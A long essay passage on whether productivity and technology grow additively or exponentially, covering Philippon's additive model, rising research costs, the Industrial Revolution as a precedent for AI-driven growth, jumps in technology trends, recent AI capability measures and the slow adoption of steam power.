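The additive model also accounts for the slowdown in US productivity growth after the early 1970s, which economists have long tried to explain. If productivity normally rises by a constant amount each year, its percentage growth rate should fall as its level rises. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, treats the post-war boom as a mystery because radical new technologies did not drive it, and calls the early end of the 1990s computer boom a disappointment. On the additive view, growth was high in the 1950s partly because the same yearly increase was large compared with the low level of productivity at the time.

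Even if total factor productivity grows in a straight line, output per hour curves upward. Better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines per worker, which raises output further. If capital earns 30% of income, as Philippon assumed, doubling total factor productivity eventually raises output per hour about 2.7-fold. Living standards therefore rise by larger amounts over time, but their percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

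### How the additive model performs in 23 countries

Additive and exponential models can both be made to fit past data, so it is fairer to test them on years not used in the fit. Philippon fitted each model to US data for 1947–1983 and compared its forecasts with actual productivity from 1984 to 2019. The additive forecast stayed close, but the exponential one was far too high.

A slowdown might also come from bad luck. Philippon's revised *Additive Growth* (2023) tests this with 5,000 simulated histories in which productivity grows exponentially, with the same average growth and year-to-year variation as in the United States. The additive model forecast slightly better than the exponential one in about a quarter of them. But its advantage was at least as large as in the real data in only about 2% of the histories, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

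Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) favour the additive model in *Is Growth Additive?*, but they made the test harder for it by giving the exponential model a 90% chance of being right at the start of the US record in 1890. They then revised the odds according to how well each model predicted productivity ten years ahead. The odds barely moved before the 1970s, then shifted almost entirely to the additive model, apart from a short reversal in the 2000s, after the computer boom. They add that Solow's choice of the exponential model in 1957 was reasonable, because his data ended in 1949 and could not separate the two models.

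They then compared the models using data for 23 countries from 1950 to 2022. The additive model's typical ten-year error was smaller than the exponential model's in 22 of them, ranging from about a quarter as large in New Zealand to four-fifths as large in Japan. In Greece, it was about 60% larger. (The paper's text names Ireland as the notable exception, but its table shows a smaller error for the additive model there.) In Philippon's earlier comparison of the same countries, the exponential model's average error was 30% to 60% higher than the additive model's.

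Fast-growing economies are an important check because their productivity rose enough to make any upward curve obvious. Taiwan's productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 in nearly a straight line, and South Korea's path was also close to straight. China's productivity stagnated until about 1980 and then began to rise strongly, and for China the test does not clearly favour either model.

Professional forecasters also seem to have learned to expect productivity growth that is closer to additive than exponential. When Jones and colleagues converted ten-year forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which go back to 1992, into forecasts of total factor productivity, the results were much closer to the additive model than to the exponential one. Where their forecasts differed from the additive model's, the model was usually closer to the outcome.

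Jones and colleagues claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation of productivity over time, and that they can reject a curve as steep as an exponential. A gentler upward curve could still fit. The result also depends on the data. When productivity figures count the gains from better education separately, US growth slows somewhat even by the additive standard. Growth also slowed by that standard in the euro area and Japan. Measured against the US level of 1947, the euro area's yearly gain fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012, while the US gain rose slightly.

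### Three increases in the size of the step

Over a longer period, the size of the step has changed. For the years before 1890, Philippon estimated British productivity from output per person by assuming that hours worked per person and capital's share of income stayed the same, which he called "heroic assumptions". He then joined the British series to the American one at 1930 and set productivity in that year at 1. He found no growth before 1650 and three periods of roughly straight-line growth since. The growth rates below follow from his steps and levels.

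| Period | Yearly step | Level at start and end | Growth rate at start and end | Average growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.35% to 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.9% to 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1930–2019 | 0.042 | 1.0 to 4.7 | 4.2% to 0.9% | 1.7% |

The averages are the best evidence for acceleration in these records, since each is more than twice the one before. But growth accelerated at the breaks. Between them, the percentage growth rate fell, and by 2019 it was back to roughly its 1830 level. A single smooth exponential would have had neither the breaks nor the declines, and a hyperbolic curve would have kept accelerating after 1930.

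The sizes of the jumps are less reliable than this general pattern. Philippon's series switches from Britain to the United States in the year of its largest break, where the step becomes nine times as large. Using US data alone, Jones and colleagues estimate that the step became three and a half times as large, rising from about 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale that starts at 1 in 1890. The 1650 break may partly reflect longer working hours, which would raise output per person without any improvement in technology. Historians have evidence that cottage industry spread and more people worked in this period. Still, the wage evidence of Bouscasse and co-authors also suggests that productivity growth began in the 1600s.

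Philippon links the later breaks to general-purpose technologies. The break around 1930 came as firms adopted electricity and the combustion engine on a large scale, decades after their invention. Computers and the internet brought no comparable break. This counts against a list that treats computing as the next point on an accelerating curve after electricity, although productivity statistics may miss some of the benefits of computing, especially from free services.

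Neither model can predict a break. Both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were far too low, because their data did not yet include the change of the 1930s. The additive model therefore forecasts productivity well as long as the size of the step stays the same, and its success up to 2022 is little evidence about whether AI will change that size.

### The rising cost of new ideas

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured productivity growth per researcher. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In the US economy since the 1930s, that number had risen about 23-fold while growth had if anything slowed, so growth per researcher had fallen about 41-fold, or roughly 5% a year. To hold growth steady, the country would have to double the number of researchers about every thirteen years.

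"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity also fell in computer chips, the standard example of exponential progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The curve stayed smooth because companies kept hiring more researchers. Extending such a curve assumes that research effort will keep rising as it has, but the number of human researchers cannot double every thirteen years forever. AI that did research would have to offset the decline in research productivity before it could speed up growth.

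Alexey Guzey and several co-authors objected in 2021 that the result depends on how one measures productivity, and that many of the series, including US total factor productivity, do not look exponential. If productivity grows by equal steps, its percentage growth falls, and dividing that falling percentage by the number of researchers exaggerates the decline. But the correction is small compared with the finding. Of the 41-fold decline, the rise in research effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower percentage growth for only about 1.8. Even if the steps are equal, needing 23 times the effort for each one is a sign that ideas have become much harder to find.

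A model by the economist Charles Jones makes the difficulty clearer:

yearly step in productivity = number of researchers × productivity^φ

If φ is 1, existing knowledge helps new research so much that a constant number of researchers produces steady percentage growth in productivity. A constant number of researchers adds the same amount to productivity each year if φ is 0, because existing knowledge then neither helps nor hinders new research. Philippon concluded that φ is about 0. But the number of researchers has grown, so if φ were 0, the yearly gains should have grown with it. Jones and colleagues accept that the additive model does not explain why they did not. Either φ is below 0, so that each discovery makes the next one harder, or much of the extra research adds little to measured productivity.

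### Clancy's test of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent

People who expect AI to bring explosive growth often answer doubters by pointing to the Industrial Revolution. They argue that growth of 20% or 30% a year sounds absurd today, but modern growth would have sounded just as absurd in 1700. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites several forecasts of explosive growth, including 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

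Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, examined the comparison. Matt Clancy is an economist who had already debated explosive growth with the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*. His argument runs as follows:

1. Between 1252 and 1652, British output per person grew by an average of 0.07% a year. Between 1850 and 1913 it grew by 1.02% a year, about fifteen times as fast.
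2. Ten times the old average was only 0.7%. Single years with that much growth were relatively common at the start of the Industrial Revolution.
3. Years with ten times the modern average are much rarer. If the average is 2%, such a year needs growth of 20%.
4. A fairer measure of the acceleration is therefore the rise in average growth divided by the standard deviation of growth from year to year, that is, by how much growth normally varies around its average.
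5. An equal shift today, measured in this way, would take growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

Some invented numbers show how the fourth step works. The British average rose by 0.95 percentage points. If growth had typically varied by 4 points a year before the break, the rise equaled a little under a quarter of that variation. In a modern economy that grows by 2% on average and typically varies by 3 points, a shift of the same proportion would add about 0.7 points and bring growth to 2.7%.

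### Is normal variation a better measure than the multiple?

The simple multiple has a serious weakness, because it divides by the growth rate before the break, which is close to zero and not known precisely. The table shows how the forecast changes across three values of that rate, with later British growth held at 1.02% and modern growth assumed to be 2%. The highest value is close to the revised estimate of productivity growth for 1600–1800.

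| Growth before the break | Multiple | Forecast by multiplying | Rise in percentage points | Forecast by adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 34 | 68% | 0.99 | 3.0% |
| 0.07% | 15 | 29% | 0.95 | 3.0% |
| 0.2% | 5 | 10% | 0.82 | 2.8% |

Changing the starting rate by less than 0.2 percentage points moves the first forecast from 68% to 10% but barely affects the second. Adding the British rise to modern growth gives nearly the same answer as Clancy's method, so his conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of standard deviations, as long as one doesn't multiply.

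For describing how much life changes between one generation and the next, though, the multiple is better than a shift of a fraction of a standard deviation. At 0.07% a year, income per person takes about 990 years to double, and at 1.02% it takes 68.

Clancy's measure also has a problem, because normal variation in growth has no clear connection with what a technology can do. Harvests and epidemics made growth in early Britain uneven, and errors in the estimates probably make it look more uneven than it was. This variation makes the Industrial Revolution appear smaller. If governments today became better at preventing recessions, growth would vary less and the forecast for AI would go down, which makes little sense.

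Year-to-year variation also matters much less over long periods. If annual growth typically varies by 4 points and the years are independent, average growth over 63 years, the length of Clancy's later period, typically varies by only half a point. The British rise of 0.95 points was hard to notice in any one year but substantial over a lifetime.

Clancy's measure is the better reply to the argument about absurdity, because people in 1700 had seen many years of 1% growth, even if they had never seen it last, while nobody in a leading economy has seen a normal year of 20% growth. But as a forecast of what AI could do, 2.8% is no better supported than 30%, because neither figure is based on an explanation of why growth sped up.

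*Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers such an account. According to the post, industry was growing before the Industrial Revolution, but limited land held the economy back until around 1800, when steam let producers substitute other inputs for land. This resembles the revised findings of Bouscasse and co-authors. The equivalent today would be an escape from the limited supply of human labour, and its effect would depend on how much of that labour AI could replace, not on the size of the British jump. The post cautions against taking the comparison too far, because labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

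Countries that industrialised later show that an economy can reorganise much faster than Britain did. Tooze's *Modern growth surges* cites figures from the economist Branko Milanović for growth in income per person: 1.3% a year in the United States from 1865 to 1914, 7.1% in Japan from 1952 to 1991 and 8.1% in China from 1978 to 2022. At the Chinese rate, income rises about 31-fold in 44 years. But Japan and China could copy technologies, factories and management methods already in use elsewhere. Their records suggest that building and retraining need not limit growth to 2.8%, but are not evidence of how fast the leading economies can find new things to build.

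Moll and Imas expect something in between, with perhaps 4–5% annual growth as a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. The forecasts also differ in how soon anyone could check them. If growth varies by 2 points from year to year, a rise from 2% to 2.8% would take about 25 years of data to distinguish from chance, while a rise to 10% would stand out in the first year.

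## Performance and cost of single technologies, from coal to nuclear weapons, computers and AI

Productivity statistics combine every technology in an economy into one number, which can be steady even when some technologies improve quickly and others don't improve at all. Measuring each technology in its own unit avoids this problem, but tons of coal, calculations per dollar and the blast from a kilogram of explosive have no common scale. These technologies can therefore share a curve only in a looser sense, if they all improve at the same percentage rate or if their rates of improvement all increase together.

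### Coal and Henry Adams's law

The American historian Henry Adams looked for such a curve in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, using the world's coal output as a gauge of progress. He estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the increase came from better engines, which by 1900 got three or four times as much power from each ton as in 1840. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase, so the tonnage must have grown 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

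That is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration in Adams's law comes from the centuries for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling period of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, carried the same ratio back to 1400 "to save trouble", and left statisticians to correct it. His check on the nineteenth century was not much stronger. He took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905, halved it every ten years, and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

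Adams expected Americans in the year 2000 to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied world power use about a thousandfold during the twentieth century. In Our World in Data's long-run series, energy use grew only about tenfold, and more efficient machines can explain only a small part of the difference. In the United States, energy use per person stopped rising in the 1970s and has since fallen. Adams took the discovery of radium as proof that energy was inexhaustible. He was right that atoms hold an enormous amount of energy, but its use did not keep growing at the old rate.

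### Kurzweil's overlapping S-curves

Later versions of the idea rely on computing instead of energy. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each method of computing follows an S-curve, that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limits, and that the S-curves together form one long upward line. His sequence runs from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

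For 49 machines built during the twentieth century, Kurzweil plotted the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He explained the pattern with two loops. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, which by itself gives an exponential in his model. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. His formula for the trend was:

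calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The doubling times in the table follow from this formula.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11,000 trillion | 0.9 years |

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20,000 trillion calculations per second, around 2023. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a personal newsletter, even his own later data fell short of that figure by a factor of about 100. On his curve, that is a delay of only six or seven years. But if the newsletter is right, computing power per dollar also apparently stopped accelerating, though it kept growing exponentially. Growth from his formula's value for 2000 to about 100 trillion in 2023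 means a doubling every 18 months, so the doubling time got longer when he had predicted it would get shorter.

Critics' accusation that Kurzweil chose data that suit him does little to weaken the computing chart. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply published on the website Edge, he asked whether anyone could imagine a calculator from around 1901 that offered better value than the machines of 2001. Choosing different machines could change the shape of the line slightly, but it could not remove an increase of 14 orders of magnitude.

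The charge is much more serious for the milestones in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which show shorter and shorter gaps between major events from the big bang to the internet. The data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who reviewed the book harshly. Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth* that he had collected fourteen lists of milestones, not all of them independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and he had added the dates to another. A third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil counted an average of thirteen of these lists as a fifteenth source.

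Even independent lists can share the bias towards recent events that affects counts of revolutions. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on recent breakthroughs. Printing reached the West around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If each later gap were also half the one before, the gaps would add up to 96 years, and history would converge in 1540. In a later essay, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber suggested that people may give equal space in memory to longer and longer stretches of the past.

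*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that if a list includes only the few most important events in 700,000 years, people should remember them however old they are. Its forecasts also depend heavily on the six latest milestones, which are too recent for anyone to have forgotten the other events that could have been listed. This reduces the problem of forgetting, but someone still has to choose the six events, and six recent points are little evidence for a law that covers 700,000 years.

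Modis (2012) thought that the acceleration was about to end. He pointed out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that if the exponential pattern of milestones continued, 2025 would bring more of them than the entire twentieth century. Few people would say that it did. He also argued that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off in turn. He calculated that an S-curve falls clearly behind the matching exponential, by about 15%, only once it has reached 13% of its ceiling. At that point it can still grow about sevenfold.

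From this and a few examples, Modis concluded that Kurzweil's trends would grow only about another tenfold. But a trend that has not yet visibly bent has at least sevenfold growth left, and its ceiling could be a million times its current level. Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level, but the largest chips passed that limit by about 2020.

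### How well cost trends forecast

The economist William Nordhaus measured computing over a longer period than Kurzweil did, starting with calculation by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Some of the smooth acceleration in Kurzweil's chart may therefore be a slow period followed by a fast one. Modis noted that Gordon Moore revised Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, toward slower growth, raising the doubling time from one year in 1965 to two years in 1975.

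Many other technologies become cheaper at a fairly constant percentage rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 of them with a model called a random walk with drift:

log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost − average yearly fall + random shock

In this model, each forecast starts from the latest cost, and costs do not return to an old trend line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond also allowed the shock in one year to affect the next. They tested the model by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with actual costs. Once adjusted for the technology and the number of years ahead, the errors followed a single distribution, so forecasters can estimate in advance how wrong such a forecast is likely to be.

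Suppose a cost has fallen by an average of 10% a year for twenty years, with independent yearly shocks of typically 10%. A forecast that extends this trend will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 1.9 after twenty, because shocks accumulate and twenty years of data give only a rough estimate of the average fall. The forecast is still useful, because the cost should fall about eightfold over the next twenty years.

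This is good evidence that progress within a technology is regular, but it gives little support to the single-curve claim. Farmer and Lafond found that costs fall at different rates in different technologies. Fifty-three technologies can therefore follow up to 53 different exponentials, and the rate for one is little help in predicting the rate for another.

Cumulative production, rather than the passage of time, may drive costs down. Under Wright's law, costs drop by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units produced doubles. In a comparison quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Nagy and colleagues (2013) found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart while production grows steadily. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20% and production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11% a year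 under either law. But if production stops growing, costs fall more slowly under Wright's law and at the same rate as before under Moore's law.

### Jumps in past trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, looked for cases where technologies jumped ahead of their past trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump by how many years earlier a result arrived than the trend predicted. For example, if performance had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

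The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, 39 of them of more than a century. Many of these occurred in trends so noisy or sparse that a jump meant little. Only ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so such jumps are probably less common among technologies in general.

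| Event or period | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 years |
| A new class of superconductors, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 years |
| Penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | none over ten years |
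| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | none over ten years |

A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it brought a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin was far less unpleasant than earlier syphilis drugs, but the death rate from syphilis was already falling quickly. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also found that a jump often marks the start of a faster trend. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. This pattern fits a series of separate exponentials better than one smooth curve.

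Grace found no obvious increase in the frequency of jumps since 1800. Seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900, counting those of between ten and a hundred years, had happened by 1960. If all technology were speeding up along one curve, more of them should have come later. But nine cases from a selected sample are not enough to settle the question.

The study also includes the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, which followed a hyperbolic curve. It grew faster and faster until the trend pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Shortly before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four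 decades.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The atomic bomb was the clearest jump in the study. Grace (2015) noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960.

The figure of 7,000 years depends on measuring progress in doublings. According to Grace, explosive power per unit of weight had doubled slightly less than twice in 1,100 years, then more than eleven times with the first bomb. At about 600 years per doubling, eleven doublings would take 6,600 years. If explosives had instead been improving by the same amount each year, the earlier rise from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT would imply a jump of roughly 3 million years. The bomb was far outside the old trend under either assumption.

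Measured by cost, the jump disappears. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives these rough estimates, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned US arsenal of 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

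The figures for ordinary explosives cover only the material, while those for atomic bombs include the whole weapon, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to nuclear weapons. Still, nothing suggests that the first atomic bombs offered much more explosive power for the money. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong post, objected that people had found the one measure that made the bomb look ordinary. Energy per unit of weight is surely more relevant to the bomb's effect on war, because a bomb light enough for a single aircraft to carry could destroy a city, but cost is more relevant to whether an invention can spread through an economy.

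Grace explained that people who cite the nuclear bomb as a precedent for sudden progress in AI are often thinking of how quickly a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive once it is large enough. That change happens within one device, so it is not evidence of how fast the technology improved from year to year. AI Impacts thought the jump in explosive power came mainly from the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not from the chain reaction.

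Nuclear power uses the same physics as nuclear weapons, but its costs did not fall like those of computing. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering et al., 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. It found that construction costs rose rapidly in the United States and more mildly in many other countries, although they fell in some countries and periods. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that costs rose with experience even in France, which had one of the most successful building programmes. This is the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. A jump in physical capability therefore does not guarantee that a technology will get steadily cheaper afterwards.

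### The internet

The internet continued a long exponential rise in the capacity to send data, which began with telegraphs and telephones, without adding a jump. AI Impacts tracked how much data communication systems could carry, multiplied by how far they could carry it, from 1840 to 2015. It found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

The number of computers on the network also grew exponentially. Kurzweil noted that it went from 20,000 to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. The percentage growth was the same, but only the second increase was large enough for the public to notice.

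The number of people online must follow an S-curve because it cannot exceed the world's population, but forecasters can badly misjudge where the curve will level off. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to 33% in ten years and then pause. By 2018, about half the world was online. The United States and the European Union had only about a ninth of the world's population, so the share online elsewhere must have been well over 40%.

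Smooth totals can also hide a lot of disruption. The dot-com crash was a large event for investors and employees, but the boom and bust did not even appear as a blip on Kurzweil's curve of US online sales, according to the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of his talk.

### AI since 2019

The AI trends that AI Impacts studied were fairly smooth. Apart from chess, it looked at AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current AI boom, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress. Two newer measures cover general-purpose models.

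The first is the *50% time horizon* from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

| Model | Date | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
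| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 in a year and the second by 17. METR then found a problem in its statistical model, and correcting it lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). A 20% cut equals only about a month of growth at the 89-day doubling rate.

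The choice of data affects the rate more. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a doubling time of roughly four months, which multiplies the horizon by 8 rather than 17 in a year. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found a doubling time of 4.2 months in May, but for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Both rates are still faster than METR's average since 2019.

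Epoch found a similar change with a different method. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The two measures are not fully independent, because both follow the leading models and many of the same companies' products. But they use different tests, so their agreement makes it less likely that the change comes from one flawed set of tasks.

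So far the bend in the curve looks more like a switch to a steeper exponential than like hyperbolic growth, though either would differ from the single smooth exponential that Altman described. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the Epoch index rose by about 16 points a year, close to its average since 2024, and the later estimates of METR's doubling time are no shorter than 89 days. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, such as o1, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. This resembles one of Kurzweil's new methods taking over, except that the new exponential is steeper than the old one. Less than three years of data is too little to show how long the faster growth will last.

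METR's measure is also near its upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the result for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. If the curve flattens after this point, that could mean that progress has slowed or that the tests are too short. The Epoch index is the better guide to the months since then, because researchers can add harder benchmarks when models master the old ones. The index is therefore itself a chain of S-curves, since no benchmark score can exceed 100%.

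The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used to measure progress. METR's measure grows by a roughly constant percentage and Epoch's by a roughly constant number of points, though both cover the same few years. Two people could therefore agree on how capable each model is, yet one could call the progress exponential and the other linear.

### What a change of units can hide

Whether the transatlantic telegraph counts as a jump depends on the measure. The cable of 1858 sped up short messages by the equivalent of more than 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but it caused no jump in the total capacity of communication systems over distance. Grace calculated that the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

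Jumps are most common in measures that matter least to the economy as a whole. In the AI Impacts study, features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Someone can build an enormous ship by accepting a loss, as the owners of the *Great Eastern* did. The atomic bomb was the study's largest jump of the twentieth century, yet productivity in the leading economies shows no break in 1945.

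But smooth progress in a technology can produce a sudden change in its use. The first powered aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then improved for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ship. AI could follow the same pattern in jobs where a system is of little use until it can finish the whole task without help. AI's effect on such a job might then go from almost nothing to very large within a year or two, even if the time horizon kept doubling at the same rate.

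## How long firms took to use steam, electricity, computers and AI well

A steam engine or an electric motor usually helped a factory owner less at first than it did later, because the rest of the factory still suited the power source it replaced. Decades can therefore pass before most firms buy a new general-purpose technology, and more years before those firms become noticeably more productive.

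Economists call the changes that users must work out for themselves *co-invention*. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that whether a firm adopts a technology depends on the cost of co-invention and the particular benefit the technology offers. But some delays have little to do with reorganisation. Early versions may cost too much for most uses, and even a technology that firms use well barely affects national statistics while few industries have it. Cheaper and better AI models would shorten a delay caused by price, but not necessarily one caused by slow reorganisation.

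### Steam was too expensive for most uses until the 1840s

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam then added to British output per worker. The method adds the effect of having more engines to the effect of cheaper power from each engine. For engines in mines and factories between 1870 and 1910, the calculation goes like this:

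- Steam engines earned about 2.2% of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.
- The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0, in 1900 prices. On Britain's 9.66 million steam horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.8% of national output. Spread over forty years, it comes to about 0.05 points a year.
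- Together, the two effects added 0.14 points a year.

The same method gives these contributions for other periods, with railways counted separately:

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

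Steam added almost nothing during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1830, Britain got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of its capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

Much of the delay in adopting steam after Watt was the time it took to improve the engine, rather than slowness among users, and mill owners had good reason to wait for a better one. In a textile mill near cheap coal, one horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, as engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high pressure. A Watt engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do the work that a mid-century high-pressure engine did with 5.

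Crafts put the delay for steam at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts steam's peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's engine. In the table, steam's first sizeable contribution came after about 60 years, nearly all of it from railways. The starting date is also debatable, since Britain already had about 5,000 horsepower of steam in 1760.

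Growth accounting leaves out spillovers, such as the gains when steam let factories cluster in cities. Crafts thought these were negligible before 1850 and perhaps much larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's main effect on growth appear even later. The method also cannot show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people might have invested the same money in something else.

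### French cotton mills had the machines but not the layout

Reorganisation is easier to study in French cotton spinning, where mill owners could buy working machines before anyone knew how best to arrange them. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2020), Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer used historical surveys to compare spinning mills in 1806 and 1840. Before mechanisation, cotton was spun at home, mostly by women. The new machines needed water power and closer supervision, so owners had to build factories and bring workers into them. For comparison, the economists used iron and paper making, where producers had run plants for centuries and could fit new equipment into them.

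Few of the early mill owners had relevant experience. In a sample of 148 owners, 62.5% were traders, bankers or commercial employees. They had to learn how to stop vibrating machines from shaking the walls apart, get daylight to the spindles, and avoid fires where gas lamps burned near cotton dust. They also had to find a new way to pay workers, because paying by the piece made little sense when the whole production line set the pace. British manufacturers began to write down good practice in manuals only in the 1830s.

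Productivity in the spinning mills rose by 82% between 1806 and 1840, after the mills had already mechanised. It also rose by 68% in metallurgy and 33% in paper, so the size of the increase in cotton is weak evidence that layout was important. The way productivity rose is more convincing evidence. In metallurgy and paper, weak and strong plants both improved. In cotton, productivity varied widely in 1806, and most of the later increase came from the least productive mills closing and better ones opening, because few of the weak mills improved.

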